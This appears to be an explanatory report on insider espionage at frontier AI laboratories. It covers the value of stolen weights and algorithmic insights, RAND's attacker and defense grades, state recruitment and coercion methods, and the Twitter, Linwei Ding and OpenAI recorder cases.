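# Insider threat at frontier AI laboratories: espionage, coercion and the number of employees with privileged access

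## What can an insider at an AI laboratory steal, and what is it worth?

A frontier AI laboratory, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is a company that develops the most capable AI models of its time. Apart from its computers, such a company mostly owns information in the form of files, code and what its staff have learned through trial and error. Rival companies want that information, and so do governments, which treat AI as a matter of military and economic power. One way to get it is through an insider, a person with authorized access to an organization's systems, premises or knowledge. The word usually means an employee, but a contractor or an office cleaner can be an insider too.

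An outside hacker has to break in, and each step, such as stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw, gives the defender something to block or notice. An insider already has a working password and a badge. When a researcher opens a document on how the company trains its models, the log looks the same whether she is doing her job or planning to describe the document to an intelligence officer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, therefore defines theft by the transfer rather than the access, so an employee who passes a secret to someone not allowed to read it has taken it without authorization, even if she was allowed to read it herself.

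### A file of two terabytes and a minute of talk

An insider can mainly steal model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model without repeating the training. Algorithmic insights, which some writers call algorithmic secrets, are techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort them by the stage at which a developer uses them. Some concern training itself, such as the layout of the network or a better way to clean the data. Others turn a newly trained model into a useful assistant, or make a finished model cheaper to run. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

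An insider could steal model weights or insights, and the weights are far larger. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario forecast AI 2027, assumes about 2 terabytes for the weights of a frontier model. It measures insights by a single kilobyte, taken from the 10 kilobytes of text that would have been most useful to a rival in the past month. A kilobyte holds about 170 words of English, which take a little over a minute to read aloud. Dean mistakenly puts the ratio at about a million to one; 2 terabytes is two billion times 1 kilobyte.

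This is why limits on outgoing data protect weights and do almost nothing for insights. A thief who wants 2 terabytes within two months, the period Dean uses, must move some 33 gigabytes every day without anyone noticing. Suppose the laboratory lets only 1 gigabyte a day leave the servers that hold the weights. The theft now takes 2,000 days, about five and a half years, and the model will be a museum piece before the copy is complete. The kilobyte uses up a millionth of one day's allowance. Tighten the limit a thousandfold, to 1 megabyte a day, and the weights would need more than 5,000 years, while the kilobyte still gets out at once. (The limit has to cover every exit, of course. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.)

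An insider can take a kilobyte of insights without sending it over the data center's network, so filters there won't catch the theft. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but people have to work with insights, so these end up on laptops, in chat channels, on slides for management and in researchers' heads. Dean thinks that employees with broad access could probably reproduce the important ones from memory.

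A thief who gets the weights can sometimes use them to work out part of how the developer made the model.

### RAND's grades of attacker and defense

Much of the writing on this subject uses two scales from an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and the 2026 study reproduces them. The operational capacity scale, OC1 to OC5, grades attackers by the people, time and money behind one operation. The security level scale, SL1 to SL5, grades defenses, and each level is meant to stop attackers at the matching OC level.

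| Grade | Who attacks | Rough scale of one operation | What the matching security level promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart them |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money and skill but real access | SL3 can likely thwart them |
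| 4 | Leading state services, standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 can likely thwart most such operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, top priority | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, plus access built over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations |

In the last row, at the top of the scale, the RAND report describes only a claim of success that somebody could defend, whereas it predicts success at the lower levels.

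Insiders are grouped with crime syndicates because a robust defense against either takes about the same investment, although the measures overlap only in part. An employee who steals alone has little money and perhaps no training in theft, but may be a senior member of the research team, whose access makes up for these disadvantages.

OC3 describes an insider who acts alone or for a criminal or commercial buyer. An insider run by a state is part of an operation with a hundred or a thousand specialists, some of them trained in recruiting and handling people. The operation also has the state's legal cover and its power to intercept communications, so it belongs at OC4 or OC5, whatever the employee's own skills. Dean likewise assumes in the forecast that each grade from OC3 upward can compromise insiders at a higher rate than the one below. A laboratory that has reached SL3 may therefore well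 stop an angry engineer who copies files on the way out, but fail to stop the same engineer acting on instructions from a professional intelligence service. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an agent planted by a state remains difficult to detect even at SL4, and the main protection is to limit how much any one person can access.

In May 2025, twenty specialists in AI research and security took part in a RAND exercise, half at a workshop in San Francisco and half remotely. They rated how feasible each method of attack was for each grade of attacker. Workshop participants consistently put human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through people, at the top of their concerns. These are the informed opinions of a small group and are not based on a count of incidents.

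### What makes an insight easy to steal

Some insights fit in a kilobyte, but a custom training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorize. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe four properties that determine how exposed an insight is. The first is size and complexity, since a short idea is easier to pass on than a long one. The second is access, meaning how many people need the insight for their work. The third is the medium, which determines which collection methods will work. An insight may be in a document, in a codebase or only in somebody's head. The fourth is observability, or how much outsiders can infer from the product itself. Two further properties affect what a thief would pay: transferability, or how well the insight carries over to other models and hardware, and shelf life, the time until it is outdated or somebody else finds it.

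The study's example is a hypothetical in which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first widely used chatbots, was a secret before its publication in 2017. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the one they prefer. A separate scoring model learns to predict those preferences, and the original model then learns to give answers that the scoring model rates highly.

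That description gives the core of the method in about 35 words, which makes it nearly impossible to protect. Access would have been fairly wide, because researchers, engineers and the staff who instruct the human raters would all have needed some version of the idea. It would have appeared in code, rating guidelines and conversation. Outsiders could have seen that a model had become better at following instructions, and might have guessed that human ratings were involved, but they could not have learned the details from the product. The method is about as transferable as anything can be, since it improves almost any language model, and it has stayed useful for many generations of models.

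A thief who stole the idea of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 would have gained an advantage on every language model they could train afterwards, according to RAND, but no working model. That advantage was still uncertain in 2017, when the original experiments dealt with video games and simulated robots. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which applied the method to following written instructions, came in 2022. A spy who reported the idea in the first year would have needed superiors who could recognise promising research and were willing to wait for results.

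Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong correlation between how valuable a secret is and how much information it contains. Participants in their workshop said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design underneath modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Another example comes from the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which lists, next to the huge gain from the transformer, a mistake that the field corrected only in 2022 about how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more training text. The correction, which was to use more text and a smaller model, fits in one sentence.

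### What a leak is worth

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model the same day and adapt it, but newer models will overtake it. Stolen insights help to build the next model and the one after that. Researchers quantify these insights by estimating how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an older estimate that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. It comes from work on models from 2012 to 2023, in which the requirement halved roughly every eight months. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts many tests of ability on a common scale, estimates a fall of about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a fall of 16 to 60 times a year for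 models from 2023 to 2025. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The MIRI figure includes improvements made after the main training run and tracks the model that reaches or exceeds each level with the least computing power, so it describes how fast the requirement falls for developers who are catching up. Those developers can learn from the leaders' products and papers, so the figure is a poor measure of what the leaders keep secret.

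Laboratories now put methods ahead of scale. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities over the past few years, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thought it possible that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run.

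These rates give a rough estimate of what a recipient six months behind in technique would gain from a source who handed over everything. Half a year of progress divides the computing power needed to train a given model by the square root of the yearly factor, which is about 1.7 at the old rate, 2.4 at Epoch AI's, and between 4 and 8 at MIRI's. The recipient could then train the same model with between six-tenths and an eighth of the computing power it needed before. This is the most the recipient could gain, because no single source knows everything and publications would have supplied a good part of the six months' progress anyway. Still, for a state that finds advanced chips hard to buy, even the smallest of these gains is a great deal to get from one person.

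AI companies also act as if their research knowledge would be valuable to rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR, an evaluation group, had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research, saying it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying publication would risk handing others "a roadmap" to go faster. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes even a curve of past loss figures as helpful to competitors, but includes the curve anyway. Companies have commercial reasons to overrate their secrets, so this behavior shows what they believe the knowledge is worth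 to a rival but doesn't prove that it is worth that much.

### Why a leak may be worth less

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen training method is useful only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief who lacks these can sell it to someone who has them. Despite the emphasis on algorithms, Kaplan described computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments as well as for the final run. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. A perfect leak would immediately remove the difference in technique, but the American laboratories would keep their hardware advantage and could still run more experiments.

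Insights also lose their value, some within weeks and others over years, and a thief may not be able to tell which will last. This is why Dean's yardstick counts only information from the past month. A source who stays in place and reports every month is therefore worth far more than a single haul of documents, and the number to worry about is how many employees are leaking at any given time.

Rivals also catch up by means other than espionage. Researchers publish, and they take what they remember to new employers. Companies can also query a rival's public model and train their own on its answers, which is called distillation. The ChinaTalk article groups these channels, together with espionage, under the cycling term "drafting". Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, counted by release date. The article relies on an estimate that the hardware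 gap alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of them. It suggests that the full benefit of following may be somewhat larger, partly because of model theft and word of new research techniques. On these figures, the open and semi-open channels account for much of the catching up that might otherwise be credited to spies, and nobody has isolated the spies' share.

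Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users and screen for attempts to harvest it. Anthropic reports early evidence that this has cut the data reaching distillers by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. If governments that have relied on public access to the models can collect less data that way, insiders become more valuable to them.

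## How does a state turn an employee into a source?

An intelligence service that wants a laboratory's secrets needs someone inside to hand them over or reveal them by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, seven of which work through people: bribes and cooperation, extortion, seduction, candidate placement, leverage over the organization, former employees, and elicitation (drawing out secrets through seemingly ordinary conversation). RAND described the first five in its 2024 report on model weights and added the last two for the 2026 study of insights.

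### Buying, charming and asking

To bribe an employee, a state needs money and an officer with time to get to know her. She can then leak anything she already has access to, by copying it or describing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put in the same category people who need little payment, such as an employee who wants revenge or believes in the other side's cause. Their examples come from government. Cuba recruited Ana Montes, a Pentagon analyst, because of her political views; Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow for money; and in 2023 the US authorities arrested Navy sailors on charges of taking bribes from China. When bribery fails, the reason is usually the money, because someone has to move it and then explain it. Bribes are also less persuasive to senior researchers who earn millions, though laboratories also have contractors and office staff on ordinary pay.

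Seduction takes longer. An agent starts a relationship with an employee, who then confides in the agent or leaves a laptop within reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that research conferences and the small size of the field give agents opportunities to do this, but they cite only a magazine history of the "honey trap" and no case from a technology company. The approach works on one person at a time and can fail if the target mentions the partner to a colleague who starts asking questions.

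Elicitation lets a state get information from an employee without recruiting her. The state sends somebody with a good reason to discuss her work, perhaps at a conference dinner or in an online forum, and she answers questions that seem friendly. She may never learn that she has leaked anything. AI researchers are easy targets because their field prizes open discussion and they often don't know which details their employer regards as secret. The questioner gets a short idea or a hint about what didn't work, and has to know enough about the subject to recognize a valuable answer.

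Former employees keep their knowledge but are no longer supervised. A state can pay them, threaten them or arrange for a friendly company to hire them, and some will share a method without realizing it belongs to their old employer. RAND gives the former Google engineer Linwei Ding as an example. Their knowledge stops growing when they leave, and some insights in this field stay useful for only weeks, so an intelligence service has to reach them early.

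A state with leverage over an organization can obtain material from its employees without persuading them to betray their employer. The state builds up a financial or legal hold on a company through investments or grants that look innocent, and later uses it to force access. Staff hand over material because their managers told them to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Justice Department's accusation that Huawei used business relationships to steal trade secrets. This route can yield whole systems and documents, but it passes through contracts, lawyers and boards, any of which may block it.

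### Planted candidates and hired impostors

In candidate placement, the state trains an agent, helps the agent become a strong applicant, and waits for the agent to get a sensitive post. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the method costly but highly effective, and note that a service which does this at scale can draw on people it trained long before it picked a target. Because the agent is already loyal, the service avoids the risk that an employee it tries to recruit will go to the police. But the agent still has to beat other applicants for a job that very few people can do, and may end up on a team with no valuable information. The agent's loyalty can also change after years of good pay and new friendships.

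North Korea has found an inexpensive way to place its own workers inside American companies. They apply for remote technology jobs under stolen or invented American identities, and accomplices in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them online so that the workers appear to be in the country. In July 2025 a federal court sentenced one accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to 102 months in prison. Prosecutors said the scheme she assisted had placed workers at more than 300 American companies and earned over $17 million. KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean for its internal AI team after four video interviews and a background check, which found no problems because the identity belonged to a real person. The new hire's laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived, and the company shut it off.

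Most of these workers aim to earn wages for the regime, but the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' source code and demanded ransom for it. The cases show that a state can get many impostors through ordinary corporate hiring. They are weaker evidence that impostors could join a frontier laboratory's research team, where an applicant has to discuss difficult work with experts and then, usually, turn up in person.

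### How much do the expert ratings tell us?

RAND's participants put human intelligence first when they rated each method of attack, using definitions and worksheets they had received two weeks before the workshop. Of the twenty participants, three listed attacks through human intelligence as their expertise and one listed AI research. Most of the others came from security engineering, security management or hardware. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. It compared the ratings for attackers with ratings for defenses, and adjusted its recommended security levels where the two were far apart.

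Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the ratings in one chapter as yes-or-no answers that RAND converted to a five-point scale, and in another as scores from 1 to 5. If the answers were yes or no, a 4 means that most participants thought an attack possible, but it doesn't measure how easy they thought it was. One changed answer among twenty voters would then move the score by 0.2.

The ratings can show which routes security professionals believe are open, but not how often anyone uses them. For example, participants rated former employees as a workable route even for an amateur.

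The ranking also depends on who is asked and what the question is. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society where progress would matter most. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first, followed by sharing information about incidents. Personnel vetting is on their agenda but not among the ten most important items. The two results are compatible, since a person can consider recruitment the greatest danger and still doubt that vetting is the best way to spend money.

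### Two employees of Twitter

Saudi Arabia's approach to two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015 is a rare case in which court records show a recruitment almost from the first email. The Saudi royal court wanted to know who ran anonymous accounts that criticized it, and Twitter's staff could look that up. A jury heard the evidence on one employee, Ahmad Abouammo, and the rulings on that evidence appear in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026). The account of the other, Ali Alzabarah, comes from Wu's *Criminal Complaint* (2019), which rests on an FBI agent's sworn statement, and its claims remain allegations because Alzabarah left the country before he could be tried.

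Abouammo, an American citizen, joined Twitter in November 2013 to look after celebrities, officials and other prominent users in the Middle East. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs that included Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. The same day, Binasaker emailed to ask for help getting the prince's account verified. This was a legitimate request of the kind Twitter employed Abouammo to handle.

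They met again in London that December. Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later advertised for $42,000. Twitter staff could not accept gifts worth more than $100. The two men discussed @mujtahidd, a widely followed account that accused the royal family of corruption. Within about a week Abouammo was looking up the account in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that showed a user's email address, telephone number and IP address, and he kept checking the account until late February. Binasaker meanwhile sent him a dossier on crimes supposedly committed through the account. In February 2015 Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. Two more payments of the same size followed after Abouammo left Twitter in May.

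By then, the Saudis had a better-placed source in Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who had come to the United States on a Saudi scholarship in 2005 and worked as an engineer keeping the site running. According to Wu, the go-between was Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a marketing company that worked for the royal family. He telephoned Alzabarah in February 2015, took him to dinner and obtained his résumé. Abouammo told the FBI that he had made an introduction himself and felt bad about it. In May, Alzabarah flew to Washington and back within a day to meet the prince's staff. A week later he started looking up users. On June 6 he looked at four particular accounts, and that afternoon the Saudi official saved a note describing the people behind them. By November, Alzabarah had opened the data of more than 6,000 users, about 5,500 of them on a single day.

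Twitter confronted Alzabarah on December 2, 2015. He said he had acted out of curiosity. The company took his laptop and walked him out of the building. That evening, FBI agents watched him meet an associate, between calls involving the official in Saudi Arabia and the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles. The next morning he flew out with his wife and daughter. He resigned by email from the plane, and within a month he was working for the official's foundation.

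In October 2018, Abouammo told FBI agents visiting his Seattle home that the watch was worth $500. He then went upstairs, supposedly to fetch an invoice for his "consulting", and forged one while they waited. In August 2022 a jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as a foreign agent, and acquitted him on five, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but threw out the sentence because the victims' loss had been calculated by an outdated method, Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024) reports. In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for the false invoice because he had forged it in Seattle but was tried in California, as Bloomberg Law's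 *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) explains. The ruling did not address whether he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

The trial judge noted that no direct evidence showed that Abouammo had passed on what he looked up, because nobody recovered his encrypted messages with Binasaker. The jury had to infer that he had from the lookups, the calls and the payments. Twitter had a log of suspicious lookups, but an AI researcher's reading looks like ordinary work.

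### Threats, papers and relatives

Extortion replaces the reward with a threat of physical, legal, financial or other harm. The state needs to know the target's weak points and have some power to act on them. The employee does what a bribed one would do and leaks the same things. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the pressure can extend to threats against family members, but they cite no case in their entry and refer back to the 2024 report. Much of the discussion of coercion at AI companies similarly lacks documented cases. The means plainly exist, but there is little public evidence of their use against researchers.

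An intelligence service can create its own leverage over an employee. It asks for a small favor and plays down the breach, then tells her that she has committed a serious offense and must continue or be exposed. The Twitter case resembles the early stages of this pattern. Abouammo moved from routine requests to a forbidden gift to lookups he had to hide, and he told the FBI that "mounting pressure" from Saudi contacts was one reason he quit. The court records contain no explicit threat, though, and he kept taking Binasaker's money after he left. This kind of blackmail works only while the employee fears exposure more than the next request, so an employer that treats early confessions leniently makes it much less effective.

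Relatives in an employee's home country are harder to protect. There is solid evidence that a state uses relatives to apply pressure, but for a different purpose. In June 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men for their parts in a campaign to make a former Chinese city official return from New Jersey. The organizers had flown his elderly father from China to warn him of what would happen to the family if he refused. A government that does this to recover a fugitive could do it to obtain a training method. That is an inference about capability and willingness, and we can't estimate from the Brooklyn case how often anyone has tried it on an engineer.

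A government can also apply pressure more quietly, by refusing to renew a passport or visa or by cutting off a student's scholarship without saying why. Alzabarah had lived on Saudi money as a student. A lawsuit reported by Associated Press (2023) alleges that the Saudi Arabian Cultural Mission provided his scholarship and that it serves to monitor and harass Saudi students who criticize the kingdom. Nobody has shown that it pressured him. His private notes, which Wu quotes, read more like the complaints of an ambitious employee. He wanted credit, a permanent position and help with a problem of his father's that "a phone call to the man in charge" would solve. A government with that power could also make trouble for his father, as both men would have known.

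Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect on June 28, 2017, requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law" (in English translation). Western officials often read this as a power to conscript any Chinese citizen as a spy. Defenders of the law point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and lawful interests. Lawyers for Huawei argued in a 2018 submission to American regulators that Chinese law gave the state no authority to make the company plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied to Huawei's lawyers that the wording matters less than whether a company could in practice refuse the government.

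Clarke's point also applies to employees, and it weakens both sides' arguments from the text. If the security services can pressure a family without a statute, the limits in Article 8 offer little protection, but Article 7 also adds little to the services' power. An engineer in San Francisco with no relatives, property or plans in China has little to fear from Article 7, while one whose parents live in Shanghai would have had reason to worry even before 2017. The risk depends on personal circumstances that a passport doesn't show, which complicates any attempt to vet by nationality.

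### Why people do it, and what fear changes

People who study espionage usually sort motives into money, ideology, grievance, loyalty to another country or person, and fear, but real cases mix them. Alzabarah's notes show at least three: he asked about a reward, resented the lack of credit, and wrote that he was "very proud" of his work for the Saudi official.

The best-known research on convicted spies suggests that money matters less than it does in films. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the US Defense Department, compared Americans who began spying in different periods from 1947 to 2007. Of those who started after 1990, two-thirds had volunteered, and 80 percent received no payment. Divided loyalties had become a more common motive. These figures suggest that an intelligence service often doesn't need to recruit employees, as long as those who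 want to volunteer can easily find it.

However, these numbers are biased because they cover only spies who were caught. The FBI catches some volunteers by having an agent pose as a foreign intelligence officer, and these people count as volunteers even though they may never be paid. A well-chosen recruit of a careful intelligence service is less likely to appear in the data. Herbig's subjects were also American citizens, many with security clearances, whereas AI laboratories hire researchers from all over the world who may have close family under another government's control. Coercion could therefore be more common among laboratory staff than among Herbig's subjects, but we can't estimate how much more from her data.

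Employees who spy out of fear also show different signs from other sources. A paid source may have an unexplained watch or a father with a new bank account, and an angry one has often complained to colleagues first. A frightened employee may show only strain, which looks much like overwork at a company where everyone is overworked. But she doesn't want to help, so she may hand over as little as she can or pass on material she knows is out of date. She is also the only kind of source who would benefit from being found out, if somebody can protect the people she is afraid for.

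American courts generally accept a defense of duress only if the defendant faced a threat of imminent death or serious injury and had no reasonable chance to escape or seek help. A threat to her brother's job in another country doesn't meet that test. Most people would blame her less than they blame Abouammo, but the damage to the laboratory is the same. If she reports the first threat and her employer suspends her as a risk, she may lose her income and, if the company sponsors her visa as Twitter sponsored Alzabarah's, her right to stay in the country. If she had to leave, the government that threatened her could reach her more easily.

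## What do the known cases at AI companies show?

None of the best-documented cases at AI companies involves a threat of that kind. Most are about engineers who took files to a new job or a start-up. The two cases with the fullest public record are those of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing trade secrets, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, who is awaiting trial over a recorder hidden at OpenAI's headquarters.

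### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding moved from China to California in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019 as a mid-level software engineer. He worked on the data centers where Google trains its AI models, with both Google's own chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Nvidia's. Part of his job was clustering, which means connecting thousands of chips to train one model. He could read about the chips' design and configuration on Moma, Google's intranet, according to The Wire China, a business magazine. His lawyers told the jury that the documents weren't really secret because a wide range of Google employees and contractors could open much of the same material, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury disagreed that the documents weren't secret, but if the lawyers were right about how many people had access,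 plenty of others could have taken the same files.

Ding's method took no special skill. He pasted text and screenshots from Moma into the Notes app on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Drive folder. The first batch, on May 21, 2022, contained 129 files. He continued until May 2, 2023, according to NDTV Profit. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They identified 105 trade secrets in the documents. These covered the architecture of the TPU systems, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding took designs of the systems on which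 Google trains its models, but no model weights.

Google's software for catching such uploads looked for markers such as the author's identity or the internal folder a document came from, which Ding had removed by copying and pasting. The volume of activity also hid him. Google's security staff testified that the tool that tracks uploads and downloads records six million events a day. At that rate, Ding's documents made up fewer than one in a million of the year's events.

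Google came close to catching Ding in early December 2023. Its security team noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, some with information about employees, and suspected that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator called him by video at 9 a.m. California time. Ding took the call in a dark room in China, where it was 1 a.m. Meanwhile, his intern in California was swiping his badge to make it look as if he was at the office, and nobody at Google compared the badge records with the location of his laptop. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. He later downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

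In late December 2023, someone outside Google, whose identity isn't known, told the company about a presentation that Ding had given in Beijing. Google cut off his access about an hour later. FBI agents broke down his door on January 6, 2024, the day before his one-way flight to China and more than nineteen months after the first upload.

### The start-up in China

Ding had started talking to a Chinese recruiter in 2020. Several companies turned him down, and one explained that Google's systems were so self-contained that its engineers might struggle elsewhere. Stolen documents may be hard to use outside Google for the same reason.

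In May 2022, the month of the first upload, Ding spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that soon offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,000 a month. The chairman later asked him to tell the staff about Moma. Ding answered that Google's documents were confidential, but that what a person knew was no longer confidential after they left the job.

He left Rongshu in April 2023, set up his own company, Zhisuan, and was accepted into MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator. Prosecutors said he created an email account in the name of a Google vice president who had never met him, and used it to give himself a reference. In November he told investors that Zhisuan would replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. By then he had met a state-owned company in Shanghai and officials in Chongqing. Around the start of December he applied to a government talent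 program that supports experts who bring their skills to China.

Prosecutors produced no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone or opened them after the upload. They alleged, however, that a demonstration video he gave MiraclePlus presented Google's technology as his own. An expert for the defense considered it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents. In closing, his lawyer said that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports.

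### Why the espionage convictions fell

In January 2026 the jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, one of trade secret theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secret. Both crimes involve the same act, but economic espionage also requires the thief to know or intend that the theft will benefit a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains.

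On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions but acquitted him of economic espionage because of the timing of the evidence. The thefts that prosecutors had put to the jury ended in April 2023, but their evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies came from September to December. Chhabria had said at an earlier hearing that he could not infer what Ding intended in April from what he did that autumn. Ding's download to his own computer in December happened during the period of those dealings, but prosecutors had not asked the jury to treat it as a separate theft. They argued that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese state since May 2022, but did not persuade the judge.

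Chhabria also saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, as quoted in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026).

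The acquittal was therefore partly due to how prosecutors framed their case, and a different indictment might have survived. Two lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to help a foreign government. Professional agents are also hard to convict, because they leave much less evidence.

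Prosecutors asked for a sentence of nearly six years, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, and the defense asked for three months at home. The standard range was zero to six months. On September 1, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort," sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint. In another case, an engineer who pleaded guilty to stealing technology for detecting missile launches received 46 months, the US Department of Justice reports.

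On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business partners: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets, a finding that requires neither a jury nor proof that anyone meant to help Beijing. The US first used the law behind these sanctions in February, against a Russian broker, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the acquittals, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

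### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan is presumed innocent, and prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. He is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who has lived in California since 2015 and joined OpenAI's product team as a lead engineer in July 2025. He earned $385,000 a year and received shares worth $2.2 million, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

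On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. OpenAI called the device sophisticated. Its main part was a thumb-sized hobbyist circuit board with a microphone and a memory card. The card's contents were encrypted.

OpenAI said it used its own AI models to work out what the device was and which employee had put it there. Prosecutors also rely on security camera footage. They say Alfozan returned to check on the device on October 5 and left a bag in another part of the building the same day. Security staff opened the bag and found his wallet, his identity card and a second recorder, according to Dnews' *Υπάλληλος της ΑΙ κατηγορείται ότι «φύτεψε» συσκευή καταγραφής σε αίθουσα συνεδριάσεων*, a Greek report based on the BBC. The FBI arrested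 him on October 9, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh with his family on one-way tickets.

Investigators then found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. Prosecutors say that he recorded these meetings over three weeks in September, that at least one was with a foreign government, and that he also photographed the confidential terms of a deal with another company. These details come from Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times. Prosecutors also say the device behind the television had been there for only two days when staff found it. If their dates are right, he had been recording for weeks before anyone noticed.

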